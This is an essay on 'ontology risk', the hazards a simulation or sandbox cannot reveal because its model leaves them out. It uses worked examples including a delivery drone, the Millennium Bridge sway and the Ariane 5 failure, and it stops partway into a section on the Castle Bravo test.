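# Ontology risk: hazards a simulation cannot reveal because its model leaves them out

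## Execution risk and ontology risk

Ontology risk is the risk of harm from factors that a model leaves out, while execution risk is the risk of harm from factors that it represents. The distinction matters wherever people use a model to judge whether something is safe, as they do with aircraft, power stations and driverless cars. A model's results reflect only what the model contains, so a long run of good results is evidence about execution risk but may provide little evidence about ontology risk.

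A *simulation* is a model of a system that someone runs forward in time to see what would happen. A *sandbox* is a bounded, monitored environment for trying out a system before using it in the world. Either one stands in for a *target system*, the part of the real world that people hope to learn about. A model's *ontology* is the collection of things, properties, processes and connections it contains.

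The word "ontology" comes from the branch of philosophy that studies what exists, but simulation researchers already use it in another sense. Beverley and Tolk (2025), in *Ontology Enabled Hybrid Modeling and Simulation*, discuss ontologies as aids to semantic rigour: they let people and machines from different disciplines combine their models without misunderstanding. A simulation could have an excellent ontology in that sense and still leave out an important hazard.

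A simulation contains only what somebody wrote into it. A sandbox can contain real parts of the target system, which have properties that nobody listed. For example, a real drone flying in a netted hall vibrates as real drones do, even if no engineer thought about vibration, but it won't encounter rain or birds there.

Neither "execution risk" nor "ontology risk" is a standard term in the sense used here, and "execution risk" has an established meaning in business. Moneyterms' *Execution risk* defines it as the risk that a company's plans will not work, and gives the rollout of complicated new software as an example. For start-ups, BFA Global's *Execution Risk* (2020) identifies the usual cause as too little money, too few people or poor planning. The risk in a simulation does not depend on how competently anyone carries out a plan.

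### A delivery drone

A hypothetical company wants to deliver parcels by drone across a town. Its engineers build a simulator that contains the aircraft, its motors and battery, the wind, the air temperature, satellite positioning with realistic errors, and a map of the buildings. They run 1,000,000 simulated deliveries and then fly 3,000 real ones, all without a crash. The real flights produce 200 reports of minor anomalies, such as a landing half a metre off the pad, a jolt in mid-air, or a few seconds in which the drone pointed the wrong way.

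If a strong gust late in a long flight could bring the drone down, the simulated flights have some chance of showing it, because the simulator includes both wind and battery. That hazard belongs to execution risk. Suppose instead that a broadcasting mast on the edge of town disturbs the drone's compass. The simulator contains no radio signals, so a simulated drone can pass the mast repeatedly without trouble. Real flights are exposed to the mast if they go near it, and to whatever else is in the town that day. The 200 reports, one for every fifteen real flights, may therefore include problems caused by things the simulator lacks, but ordinary gusts may also be the cause. The company has not yet sorted the reports by cause.

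### The published terms

Risk analysts usually begin by distinguishing aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Learning more reduces epistemic uncertainty but does not remove aleatory uncertainty. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) explains both with a coin. How a single toss will land is aleatory, while the probability of heads is epistemic for someone who is unsure whether the coin is fair. A model can include both by representing a coin whose bias the analyst does not yet know.

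Some authors add ontological uncertainty. Gansch and Adee, who work on automated driving at Bosch, introduce it in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) through an imaginary universe of two planets. Each planet's mass is spread so evenly that the equations can treat the planet as a single point. Given the starting positions and velocities, Newton's laws yield every later position. A modeller could instead watch the planets for a long time and record how often each one appears in each region of space. For someone using only that record, a planet's position at a given moment is subject to aleatory uncertainty. Because the record is finite, its frequencies also differ somewhat from the true ones. This gap is epistemic uncertainty, and more observations narrow it.

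Then the planets begin to move in a way that contradicts both models, because a third planet, which nobody suspected, is pulling on them. Gansch and Adee use this example to illustrate ontological uncertainty, which they define as "complete ignorance in the model of a relevant aspect of the system". The equations may have the right law of gravitation and the right masses for the two known planets, but they leave out the third. The modeller learns that something is wrong only by observing the real planets, and has to add a body to fix the model, since measuring the two masses more precisely would not help.

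Nuclear engineers use a related term, completeness uncertainty, for contributors to risk that an analysis does not account for. The term appears in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method that estimates the likelihood of accidents by tracing chains of failures. In *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) treat it as one form of epistemic uncertainty rather than a separate ontological category. This is mostly a difference in classification. More importantly, they divide completeness uncertainty into omissions that the analysts know about and omissions that they do not.

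Omissions of the latter sort are "unknown unknowns", a phrase that Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made famous at a press briefing on February 12, 2002. Asked about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, he contrasted the things people know they do not know with the things they do not know they do not know. Lieutenant General William Bunker had applied the phrase to the development of weapons systems in 1968, and the aerospace industry had shortened it to "unk-unks" by the following year.

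Other literatures have their own names for much the same problem. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, lists model-structure uncertainty, deep uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty (after the economist Frank Knight) alongside the ontological kind. The preprint is a synthesis, and its author discloses that a language model wrote the prose, but its central point is easy to check by reasoning. Analysts calculate an error bar from the variables in the model, so a variable the model omits cannot widen it. In the drone company's case, even a very narrow margin of error on the simulated crash rate does not account for the mast.

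Roughly, execution risk covers the aleatory uncertainty and most of the epistemic uncertainty about a model's contents, and ontology risk corresponds to completeness uncertainty, both known and unknown. Ontology risk is broader than ontological uncertainty as Gansch and Adee describe it, because they equate that with unknown unknowns. In their example, an astronomer calculates the wrong orbits because he doesn't know about a third planet, but an astronomer who knew about the planet and left it out to keep the equations simple would calculate the same wrong orbits.

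### Unmodelled and unknown

A factor missing from a model may still be known to some people. The drone company's engineers may never have thought about radio interference, or they may have considered it and decided that six months of extra programming was too much. A radio engineer in the same building may have complained about the mast for years without meeting anyone on the simulation team. The million simulated flights come out the same in each case because the model leaves out interference in all of them.

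The hazard need not be obscure either. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) collects reasons for doubting the claims that engineers make in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. In one example, the claim is that a ground station will control a small drone anywhere within the transmitter's range, and the reason for doubt is that somebody might deliberately jam the signal. The taxonomy classes this as malicious action and reserves the label "ontological" for factors that nobody has yet identified. Jamming is a familiar danger, but it would still be a source of ontology risk for any simulator that doesn't model radio signals.

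Judge and Elahi, in *Beyond the boundaries*, use "unknown known" to mean knowledge that exists somewhere but does not reach the decision-makers, or does not move them to act. They say that apparent unknown unknowns are "all too often" of this kind. One of their examples is the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, which the official inquiry concluded could and should have been foreseen, given the obvious danger of putting such a plant on a coast prone to tsunamis. Another is the British sub-postmasters whom courts convicted of fraud on the strength of unreliable computer records, while people inside the organisations involved knew of serious doubts about the data. These examples were picked after the event, so they establish that unknown knowns occur and can have terrible consequences, but not what proportion of apparent unknown unknowns they account for.

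Analysts routinely leave things out of their models on purpose. Drouin and colleagues mention plants that have no earthquake analysis and plants whose owners have chosen not to model accidents during shutdown. Analysts also leave out failure mechanisms they believe are negligible, and effects such as ageing for which they have no agreed method. When analysts know about an omission, a separate pessimistic calculation may show that the missing item could not matter much. They cannot do this for an item that nobody has identified, so Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections, such as safety margins.

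Ontology risk is relative to a model, so a hazard can change category even if nothing in the world changes. If the drone company buys a second simulator that includes radio signals and their effect on compasses, the mast is a source of execution risk for the new simulator and of ontology risk for the old one. The purchase doesn't make the drone any safer, but a simulated flight might now encounter the hazard.

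A surprising result does not always mean that the model left something out. Suppose the simulator shows that wind funnelling between two particular towers, combined with an ordinary positioning error, pushes the drone into a wall. Even if nobody at the company had imagined this, it is execution risk, because every factor was in the simulator and running it revealed the danger. Cooper, Bramson and Ames (2014) note in *Intrinsic Uncertainties in Modeling Complex Systems* that models often prove sensitive to changes in their settings in ways their builders did not expect. Gansch and Adee suggest using the degree of surprise at new behaviour as a subjective way to tell ontological from epistemic uncertainty, but this works better for behaviour observed in the world than for behaviour in a simulation.

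### Wrong value, wrong law, missing factor

A simulation can mislead in several ways, but people often describe them all as "the model was wrong". The clear cases are as follows.

| Fault | In the two-planet model | In the drone simulator | Nearest term in Drouin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | One planet's mass is too low | Battery capacity is too high | Parameter uncertainty |
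| Wrong law | Gravity weakens with distance at the wrong rate | Battery capacity declines gently in the cold, when the real battery fails abruptly | Model uncertainty |
| Missing factor | There is no third planet | There are no radio signals | Completeness uncertainty |

A wrong value creates execution risk, because the harm comes through something the model represents. A simulation with a wrong value can still show a million flights without a failure. If the simulated battery holds more charge than the real one, the simulated drone gets home when the real one would not. Execution risk therefore covers what engineers can investigate with the model they have, even if the simulation has not yet dealt with it. In this case, they could run the flights again with a weaker battery.

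A wrong law also counts as execution risk, but it is harder to catch. Changing the capacity at room temperature cannot turn a gentle decline into an abrupt failure, so someone has to try a different curve. Drouin and colleagues give the example of the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps, where experts have competing accounts of what happens after a loss of cooling and none is clearly more correct. They generally advise checking how much the results change under different assumptions or models.

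The boundaries between these cases are not always clear. Drouin and colleagues concede that there may be no precise line between parameter and model uncertainty, since a new value can amount to a slightly different law. That distinction matters little here, because both fall under execution risk. The distinction between a wrong law and a missing factor matters more, because it separates execution risk from ontology risk. Suppose the simulator contains both wind and battery but has no link through which a cold wind chills the battery. Connections are part of a model's ontology, so the absent link counts as a missing factor, and the hazard is ontology risk.

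A missing factor can be treated mathematically as a value wrongly set to zero. Cooper and colleagues write the fuller model as *F*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *c g*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the original model, *g* describes the omitted effect and *c* sets its size. The original is the case in which *c* is zero. The algebra is sound, but it assumes that someone already has the fuller model. The drone engineers have no *c* in their program to adjust. A workable test is whether they could make the hazard appear by changing what is already in the simulator, without adding any new thing, property, process or connection.

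On that test, one of Gansch and Adee's examples of epistemic uncertainty is a source of ontology risk. They imagine that the two planets are lumpy, with their mass unevenly spread, so Newton's laws still hold but the point-mass equations no longer give the exact orbits. Adjusting the mass of a point can't represent this unevenness, so the modeller has to add the distribution of mass as a new property. Gansch and Adee say that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is blurred, and offer the rule of thumb that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty its correctness.

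Catch-all categories are borderline too. Gansch and Adee sketch a model of what a car's camera will meet on the road, with illustrative probabilities of 0.6 for a car, 0.3 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for an "unknown" object. The unknown entry is useful because it keeps the other probabilities from adding up to 1 and makes engineers consider what the camera would report. But it has no size, speed or habits, so a deer that leaps a fence at dusk is still missing from the model unless someone adds deer.

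## Why more simulation runs cannot reveal a factor the model lacks

The drone company could respond to doubts about its simulator by running more flights, which would help it find rare hazards that the model already contains. Suppose that a strong gust, a cold day and a half-empty battery together bring down one simulated flight in every 100,000. A batch of 1,000 random flights has about a 1% chance of including such a crash. With 1,000,000 flights in each batch, only about one batch in 22,000 would miss it. But the chance that a simulated drone loses its heading because of the broadcasting mast is zero however many flights the company runs, because the model leaves that hazard out.

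### The same-description argument

Let *w* be the complete state of the world on a given day, including everything about the town, the aircraft and the weather. Every simulator works from a description, *d*(*w*), which records only the features its model represents.

The mast could be switched off, so that drones can pass it safely, or transmitting, so that it disturbs their compasses. The simulator's map shows an obstacle of the same height in both cases and has no entry for radio signals, so the two states have the same description.

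The result of a run depends on this description and on the random numbers that set the gusts and positioning errors. If *s* is the simulator and *r* is the list of random numbers, the output is *s*(*d*(*w*), *r*). Since *d*(*w*) is the same for the safe town and the harmful one, the output is also the same for any given *r*. Each new run changes only *r*, so however many flights the engineers simulate, nothing in the results will depend on whether the mast was on.

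Improving what the simulator already contains, such as its wind or battery model, would still leave the two towns with the same description. The runs could come out differently only if *d* included something that distinguishes the towns, such as radio field strength.

This argument is elementary logic, so the part to check is its premise that the two states share a description. That premise can fail without anybody noticing. Suppose the engineers give the simulated drone small heading errors copied from recordings of real flights over the town. If some of those flights passed the mast, the recordings contain its effects, and the description of the town now differs according to whether the mast was on. A simulated drone might then swing round for no apparent reason. The mast's effects would have entered the simulator unlabelled, through the data, and would probably appear in the wrong streets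 because nothing in the program ties them to a place.

### What a clean run does to the odds

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that something in the town interferes with compasses. She then sees 1,000,000 clean flights in a simulator that does not model such interference. Her estimate should stay at 5%, because the simulator was equally likely to produce those flights whether or not the town has interference.

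Unlike the million simulated flights, real flights past the mast can give her evidence about interference. If interference would cause a visible anomaly on one in every 100 of these flights, the probability of 300 clean flights in the harmful town would be only about 5%. After 300 clean flights, her estimate should fall from 5% to roughly a quarter of 1%.

Information theory generalises this with a result called the data-processing inequality. It uses *mutual information*, written *I*, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write *W* for the unknown state of the world, *D* for its description and *Y* for the simulator's output. If *Y* depends on the world only through *D*, apart from random numbers that are unrelated to the world, then

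*I*(*W*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *D*).

The output *Y* cannot contain more information about the world *W* than the description *D* does. For anyone who already has the description, the output adds no information about the world: *I*(*W*; *Y* | *D*) = 0. This holds whether *Y* is the result of one run or the combined results of a million.

The description may still contain indirect clues. A map that shows a bare hill above the town might make an experienced engineer suspect a transmitter, since people tend to put transmitters on hills. But she could have got that clue from the map without running the simulation.

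The inequality measures information as it would be for an ideal reasoner, who sees at once everything a description implies and so learns nothing new from a run. Real engineers do learn from runs, because they cannot read a hundred thousand lines of code and notice that a certain gust between two towers will push a drone into a wall. But even the ideal reasoner could not discover the mast, because the description implies nothing about it.

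### Monte Carlo simulations as inferences

The drone company's runs are *Monte Carlo* simulations, which use random numbers to carry out a calculation. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, argue that such a simulation is a very long inference. It can look like an experiment because nobody knows in advance which random numbers will come up, and some scientists have treated it as one. In Beisbart and Norton's account, inference works out what follows from what people already know or assume, while discovery requires contact with the world through observation or experiment. People can therefore learn about the outside world from a Monte Carlo simulation only to the extent that its builders put knowledge of that world into its assumptions.

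One of their examples is a small calculation with a known answer. They estimate the area under a quarter of a circle of radius 1 by averaging the height of the curve at random points. The true area is π/4, or about 0.785398. With 100 points, two runs with different random seeds gave 0.816 and 0.773. With 10,000 points, they gave 0.785 and 0.787. More points brought the estimates closer to each other and to the true area.

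Suppose the quarter circle is a farmer's map of a field with a radius of one kilometre, and she wants to know how much dry land she has. The map leaves out a pond of 0.05 square kilometres, so the true answer is about 0.735, but more random points will still bring her estimate closer to 0.785. The run that gave 0.773 with 100 points gave 0.787 with 10,000, so the earlier estimate was, by luck, closer to the true amount of dry land. Adding points removes the error that comes from using too few, but it can't correct for the pond missing from the map.

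Some Monte Carlo simulations do involve the real world, because they get their random numbers from a physical device such as a roulette wheel or a Geiger counter. Beisbart and Norton argue that this does not make them experiments, because a well-designed simulation gives about the same result with any device that has the right distribution, and software can replace the device. The scientists need to know the distribution beforehand, and they aren't trying to learn about the device. In a note, Beisbart and Norton allow an exception for a device that produces the right sort of random numbers with a distribution nobody knows. Software couldn't imitate such a device, and they would not object to calling the result a real experiment.

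That exception is less unusual in engineering than they suggest. If the drone company connected its simulator to a live wind gauge on the roof, the simulated gusts would come from the town's real wind and could include kinds no engineer had anticipated. The simulator still couldn't detect radio interference unless the mast happened to disturb the gauge.

Some philosophers place Monte Carlo methods somewhere between theory and experiment. Beisbart and Norton discuss one of them, Paul Humphreys, who proposed calling this "numerical experimentation". The label has little bearing on safety, because a simulation can reveal a hazard only if something connects that hazard to the output. A simulation can be an inference and still be informative. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, holds that simulations are arguments and that scientists can gain new knowledge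 by running them, much as a mathematician can learn from a proof whose premises she already accepted.

### The Millennium Bridge

A missing connection can matter as much as a missing object. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, swayed sideways under the crowds that crossed it after it opened in 2000. A model of such a bridge could include the deck, the people and the force of their footsteps, but leave out how the deck's movement affects the way people walk.

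Two simplified models, using round figures chosen for illustration, show how much difference this makes. The deck has a mass *M* of 500,000 kilograms and rocks from side to side about once a second when disturbed. Damping, the loss of energy through friction and similar effects, resists this movement with a force of *c* = 50,000 newtons for every metre per second of sideways speed. Each walker pushes the deck alternately left and right with a force of up to 25 newtons.

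In the model without feedback, the movement of the deck follows

*M x″* + *c x′* + *K x* = *F*(*t*),

where *x* is how far the deck has moved sideways, *x′* is its speed, *x″* is its acceleration, *K* is its stiffness and *F*(*t*) is the combined push of the crowd at time *t*. If 200 people happened to walk in perfect time with the deck, the sway would settle at about 1.6 centimetres on either side. If they stepped at the same pace but at random moments, their pushes would mostly cancel and the sway would be around a millimetre. Two thousand people in perfect time would produce 16 centimetres. That would be alarming, but it is still a limit. However large the crowd, the sway in this model settles down.

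The other model adds one connection. When the deck moves, people adjust their steps to keep their balance, and suppose that on average this makes each of them push a little in the direction in which the deck is already going. Let the extra push be *b* = 300 newtons for every metre per second of the deck's speed, averaged along the span. With *N* walkers, the equation becomes

*M x″* + (*c* − *N b*) *x′* + *K x* = *F*(*t*).

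Each walker cancels some of the damping. When *N b* is greater than *c*, the damping is negative, so the crowd feeds energy into the sway faster than the bridge can lose it. The critical number of walkers is

*N*\* = *c* / *b* = 4π*ζ f M* / *b*,

where *f* is the number of sways per second and *ζ* is the damping ratio, the usual engineering measure of how quickly a structure settles (about 0.8% here). A heavier or better-damped bridge can carry more people before it becomes unstable. With these figures the critical number is about 167.

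| Walkers | Damping without feedback | Damping with feedback | What happens to a small sway, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | Halves in 14 seconds |
| 50 | 50,000 | 35,000 | Halves in 20 seconds |
| 100 | 50,000 | 20,000 | Halves in 35 seconds |
| 150 | 50,000 | 5,000 | Halves in 2 minutes 19 seconds |
| 166 | 50,000 | 200 | Halves in 58 minutes |
| 167 | 50,000 | −100 | Doubles in 1 hour 56 minutes |
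| 200 | 50,000 | −10,000 | Doubles in 69 seconds |

The illustrative figures were chosen to give a threshold close to the real one, which ScienceAlert's *There's a fascinating new explanation for why crowds cause bridges to start* puts at about 165 people. Real sway would not keep doubling forever, because people would stop walking or grab the handrail, which this model also leaves out.

An engineer could simulate a million crowds of every size and never see the sway grow out of control if the model leaves out how people react to the movement. The deck's mass, the damping, the number of people and the pattern of their footsteps are the same whether or not people react, so the model's inputs are identical for a bridge that is safe with 200 people and one that is not. A test with real people on the deck can reveal the difference without being dangerous. A small sway takes 14 seconds to halve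 on the empty deck, 20 seconds with 50 walkers and 35 seconds with 100. Engineers who timed this could see that the damping was falling and estimate the critical number of walkers well before reaching it, even without knowing the cause.

The cause of the swaying has been disputed. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021), which reviews observations, experiments and models, argues that the instability caused people to fall more into step, not the other way round. This contradicts the popular explanation, summarised in the same team's *The London Millennium Footbridge Revisited* (2024), that the swaying began when a large enough crowd started to step together at the bridge's natural frequency. Walkers whose steps are unrelated can still produce negative damping on average. The simplified model above behaves this way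 too, because the random parts of people's pushes largely cancel while the parts that follow the deck's movement add up.

This disagreement matters to anyone repairing a simulator. If an engineer accepts the popular explanation, they might add a rule that people fall into step when the deck moves at a comfortable walking rhythm. The new simulator could reproduce the Millennium Bridge wobble, but it would tend to pass a bridge that sways at a rate nobody can walk to. Belykh and colleagues say that negative damping can start a large sideways vibration over a wide range of natural frequencies. Their co-author John Macdonald adds, in the University of Bristol's *The London Millennium Bridge wobble finally explained*, that the form of this particular bridge was not the problem. Even after an accident shows that a model lacks something, engineers may therefore add the wrong thing, and further runs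 of the repaired model will not reveal the mistake.

### Can a simulation surprise people?

People who work with simulations often say that their models surprise them. Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, agrees that models can surprise, but argues in *Experiments versus models* (2005) that experiments can also *confound*, meaning that they can produce results existing theory cannot explain. An economist can in principle trace a mathematical model's behaviour, however odd, back to what went into the model. An experiment on economic behaviour uses real people, who may do things that the experimenter's theory does not allow for.

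Morgan's main example is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin described in 1948. He gave students cards that made them buyers or sellers and limited the prices they could accept. He took the numbers from a standard model of supply and demand, so he knew what price the theory predicted, but the students were free to bargain. Their average price was lower than the model predicted, and they made more sales. Chamberlin came to doubt whether markets even tend towards equilibrium. Morgan points out that if his rules had forced the students to trade as the model predicted, he would have got the equilibrium price and learned nothing from it, because an experiment controlled that tightly cannot contradict the theory.

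Morgan also says that experimenters who get a strange result first suspect a fault in the set-up and try to design it away. They begin to treat the result as something that needs an explanation only when it recurs across many repetitions with different subjects. The drone company could easily stop at the first stage with its 200 anomaly reports and attribute each jolt to a loose connector.

Emily Parke, a philosopher of biology, objects to ranking experiments above simulations in general. Her main example in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege* (2014) is Richard Lenski's long-running study of evolution in the bacterium *E. coli*. In 1988 his group started twelve genetically identical populations from a single cell and kept them in identical flasks. After 10,000 generations, the mutation rate in three of the populations had risen about a hundredfold. The researchers had not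 expected this, because most new mutations are harmful. The explanation involved genes that raise the mutation rate by interfering with DNA repair. In bacteria that reproduce without sex, such a gene can spread when it is linked to a beneficial mutation elsewhere in the same genome.

The researchers suggested that the same thing might happen in wild *E. coli* and in *Salmonella*. Morgan has this kind of inference in mind, where the things in the laboratory are made of the same material as the things outside it. The researchers also drew a very different conclusion from the same flasks. In one population, the average cell size stayed level for 300 generations, rose by more than 25% in the next 100, and then stayed level for another 300. They proposed that rare beneficial mutations sweeping through the population caused the jump, and that the same process might explain sudden changes in the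 fossil record. This requires only that the fossil species evolved under similar conditions, with beneficial mutations arriving rarely, even if they don't resemble bacteria. Parke concludes that shared material matters for some questions and little for others, so nobody should judge research merely by whether it counts as an experiment or a simulation.

She then turns to surprise, where her distinction between unexpected behaviour and hidden mechanisms is more useful than Morgan's between surprise and confoundment. Unexpected behaviour appears as a system runs, and simulations produce plenty of it. In a program called Avida, self-copying pieces of code compete for computer memory and evolve. Researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they ran a copy of each new mutant in a separate test environment and killed any that had improved. The population kept adapting because some mutants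 had code that responded to inputs found only in the test environment by performing worse, so they escaped the cull. Everything this result depended on was in the program, so it belongs to execution risk.

Hidden mechanisms are features already present in the object of study that researchers don't know about. Parke's example is Barbara McClintock's discovery, while studying the patterns on maize, that genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another. Biologists had thought their positions were fixed, and a simulation of maize written on that assumption would have kept every gene in its place. Parke does argue that simulations can contain hidden mechanisms "of a sort". In Sugarscape, simulated agents follow a few simple rules about looking for sugar on a grid, and they produce migrations and unequal distributions of wealth. Nobody knew that such simple rules were enough until somebody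 ran the model. But this is a hidden consequence of rules that the programmers wrote, which is very different from McClintock's moving genes. Parke concedes that material systems arguably put researchers in a much better position to uncover mechanisms at the level of molecules, atoms or individuals.

I think Parke is right about the general argument and the narrower claim still holds, though it was never really about experiments and simulations as such.

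A test of any kind can reveal a factor only if that factor can affect the outcome. Flying a real drone in the netted hall is an experiment, but because the nets keep birds out, 10,000 flights would reveal no more about birds than a simulation that omits them. The same-description argument applies here too, with the contents of the hall in place of the simulator's description. Experiments have an advantage over simulations because they usually include factors that nobody has listed, but this advantage shrinks as the experimenter excludes more of the outside world.

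Parke is also right that simulation is sometimes enough. Her example is chemists who want to know how swapping one atom for another will change the angle of a bond in a familiar molecule. They already know so much about chemical bonds that they would learn nothing more from a laboratory experiment, which would also cost more. In safety work, however, the engineers' confidence that they know enough is one of the things in question.

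Adrian Currie's work suggests a way simulations can still help expose an omission. *The argument from surprise* (2018) describes two sources of productive surprise in science. One, often associated with experiments, is contact between theories and new observations. The other, often associated with simulations, is spelling out different parts of existing knowledge and bringing them together. Suppose the drone company replays some simulated flights for the radio engineer who has been complaining about the mast. She notices that the drone passes within 50 metres of a powerful transmitter without changing heading at all, and says this can't be right. The simulation has helped uncover the missing factor because its output conflicts with what she knows. But she supplied the knowledge about transmitters, and she needed only one replay. Showing the same programmers another million flights would not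 have had this effect.

### Where the argument stops

This argument applies only to the runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* gives a broad definition of simulation that covers the whole process of choosing a model, implementing it on a computer, studying the output and justifying conclusions about the real system. Engineers can find a missing factor during that process, for instance while arguing about which model to choose, but they would find it by thinking or by looking at the world.

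The argument also gives no reason to stop running simulations early. Suppose the drone simulator has ten settings, such as wind speed and battery charge, and each can take five values. That makes 9,765,625 combinations, so even a million flights cannot try them all. Some of the untried combinations may be deadly, and no engineer could think through nearly ten million cases by hand. Running more simulations, or choosing them better, is a sensible way to look for the deadly ones.

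A simulator's builders may also not know everything in it. Parke mentions programmers who write in a high-level language without understanding the low-level details, and large teams in which no single person understands the whole model. Running such a program can reveal rules that nobody meant to write. These might be mistakes in the simulator with no counterpart in the world, so a strange result needs checking before anyone changes a design because of it.

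The argument also weakens when engineers connect a real component to a simulated environment, as many do, because the test is then no longer a pure computation. If the drone company plugs its actual flight computer into the simulator, the test includes the computer's real timing, memory limits and tendency to overheat, whether or not anyone has listed them. The test could reveal a crash caused by any of these, but it could not reveal the mast's effect, because the compass readings would still come from the simulator. Engineers can partly work around this with fault injection, which here would mean feeding the flight computer a false heading without specifying a cause.

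Software is a special case because a simulation can run the same program that the company will use, such as the control program for a drone. Every simulated flight then includes all of the program's faults, even those nobody suspects, and can expose any that the simulated conditions trigger. But a fault that appears only when the compass swings through 40 degrees in half a second will stay hidden if the simulated compass never does that. Much the same is true when developers put a real AI agent in modelled surroundings.

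## Listing what a simulation leaves out

A simulator leaves out endlessly many things, so nobody can list them all. But engineers can make an inventory of the model by writing down how it treats each thing they know to be involved in the real activity. Doing so often reveals omissions that nobody had discussed.

Starting from the world is a better way to list what a simulation leaves out than reading through the program, which shows only what the program contains. The drone company's engineers could follow one real delivery from the warehouse to a doorstep, note everything the drone carries, passes or depends on, and ask how the simulator handles each item. Most of the answers fall under five headings.

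| Treatment | Examples from the drone simulator | What the engineers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Represented | Wind, air temperature, battery charge, positioning errors | Compare the values and laws with measurements |
| Held fixed | The map of buildings, the weight of the parcel, the age of the battery | Vary them in further runs |
| Replaced with a stand-in | A compass that always gives the true heading | Find out what the real compass does that the stand-in cannot |
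| Assumed independent | Gusts and positioning errors | Run flights in which they occur together |
| Excluded as outside operating conditions | Snow, darkness, wind above 12 metres per second | Make sure the drone cannot take off in them |

The stand-in compass shows how an inventory can lead to a hazard that nobody on the team has thought of. An engineer who has never heard of the broadcasting mast can still ask what a real compass responds to. It responds to magnetic fields from any source, so the next question is what produces such fields in the town.

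An assumption of independence is easier to overlook than a missing object, because it doesn't correspond to any particular object. Suppose that a dangerous gust and a large positioning error each occur on 1% of passes between two towers. If they are independent, they coincide once in 10,000 passes. But tall towers funnel the wind and block satellite signals, so the two problems may tend to occur at the same place and time. If half of the dangerous gusts come with a large positioning error, the two coincide once in 200 passes, which is 50 times as often.

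An exclusion protects people only if something enforces it. If the company has never simulated snow, it needs a rule that grounds the drones when snow is forecast, and somebody has to check the forecast. Each entry in the inventory should therefore explain why the simulator treats the item as it does and, if the simulator leaves it out, name the test or rule that is supposed to cover it. The loss of a rocket in 1996 shows why naming that test or rule matters.

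### A stand-in: Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends those measurements to the main computer.

The rocket had two of these units, an active one and a backup, with identical hardware and software. The design came from Ariane 4 and included a routine that aligned the unit before launch. The routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, although it had no purpose on Ariane 5 by then. It calculated a number related to horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The backup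 unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error, and the active unit did the same a fraction of a second later. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

Before the flight, engineers had run many closed-loop simulations, in which real equipment and a simulated rocket responded to each other. These covered the planned trajectory, trajectories under abnormal conditions, and equipment failures. The simulations included many items of real equipment but not the inertial units, whose output was supplied by software modules.

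The planners originally intended to include the real units in the simulation and feed them artificial signals, but decided against it in 1992. They considered the units already qualified by separate tests. The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough for checking the navigation, and only a model could simulate the units' failure modes. The units' 1-millisecond cycle also did not match the simulation's 6-millisecond cycle. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but concluded that it would have been better to sacrifice some accuracy and test the whole system together. Engineers could have checked guidance precision by other means.

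A stand-in is reasonable if another test covers what it leaves out. The separate tests subjected the units to harsher environmental conditions than engineers expected on Ariane 5, but did not simulate an Ariane 5 flight. The project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the units' specification. As a result, no test combined the real software with the real trajectory.

Engineers could have known about this fault before the launch. They had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error, but protected only four. The three they left unprotected included the one that led to the rocket's destruction. They wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anybody had checked this belief against trajectory data. After the accident, investigators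 ran the units' software with the trajectory from the flight, and the simulation reproduced the failure.

An inventory with the entry "inertial units: stand-in, covered by the supplier's tests" would have given readers a reason to ask which trajectory the supplier had used. The board similarly recommended that engineers identify the implicit assumptions in the flight software and check them against the restrictions on each piece of equipment. It also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a "declaration of limitation" stating the operating restrictions that follow from its design. The drone's compass could have one too, giving the strongest stray magnetic field in which its readings remain reliable.

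The Ariane engineers had also treated the two units as if they would fail independently. If each unit had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a random hardware fault, both would fail together about once in a million flights. But this was a design fault. Both units ran identical software and received the same excessive number, so both failed and the backup provided no protection. The board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures.

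### A contribution treated as negligible: Castle Bravo

Castle Bravo, a US thermonuclear test at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954, is the popular example of a known factor that modellers wrongly dismissed as negligible. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. According to the usual explanation, the designers treated lithium-7, the more common natural isotope of lithium, as inert. Fast neutrons can in fact split it and produce tritium, a fusion fuel.

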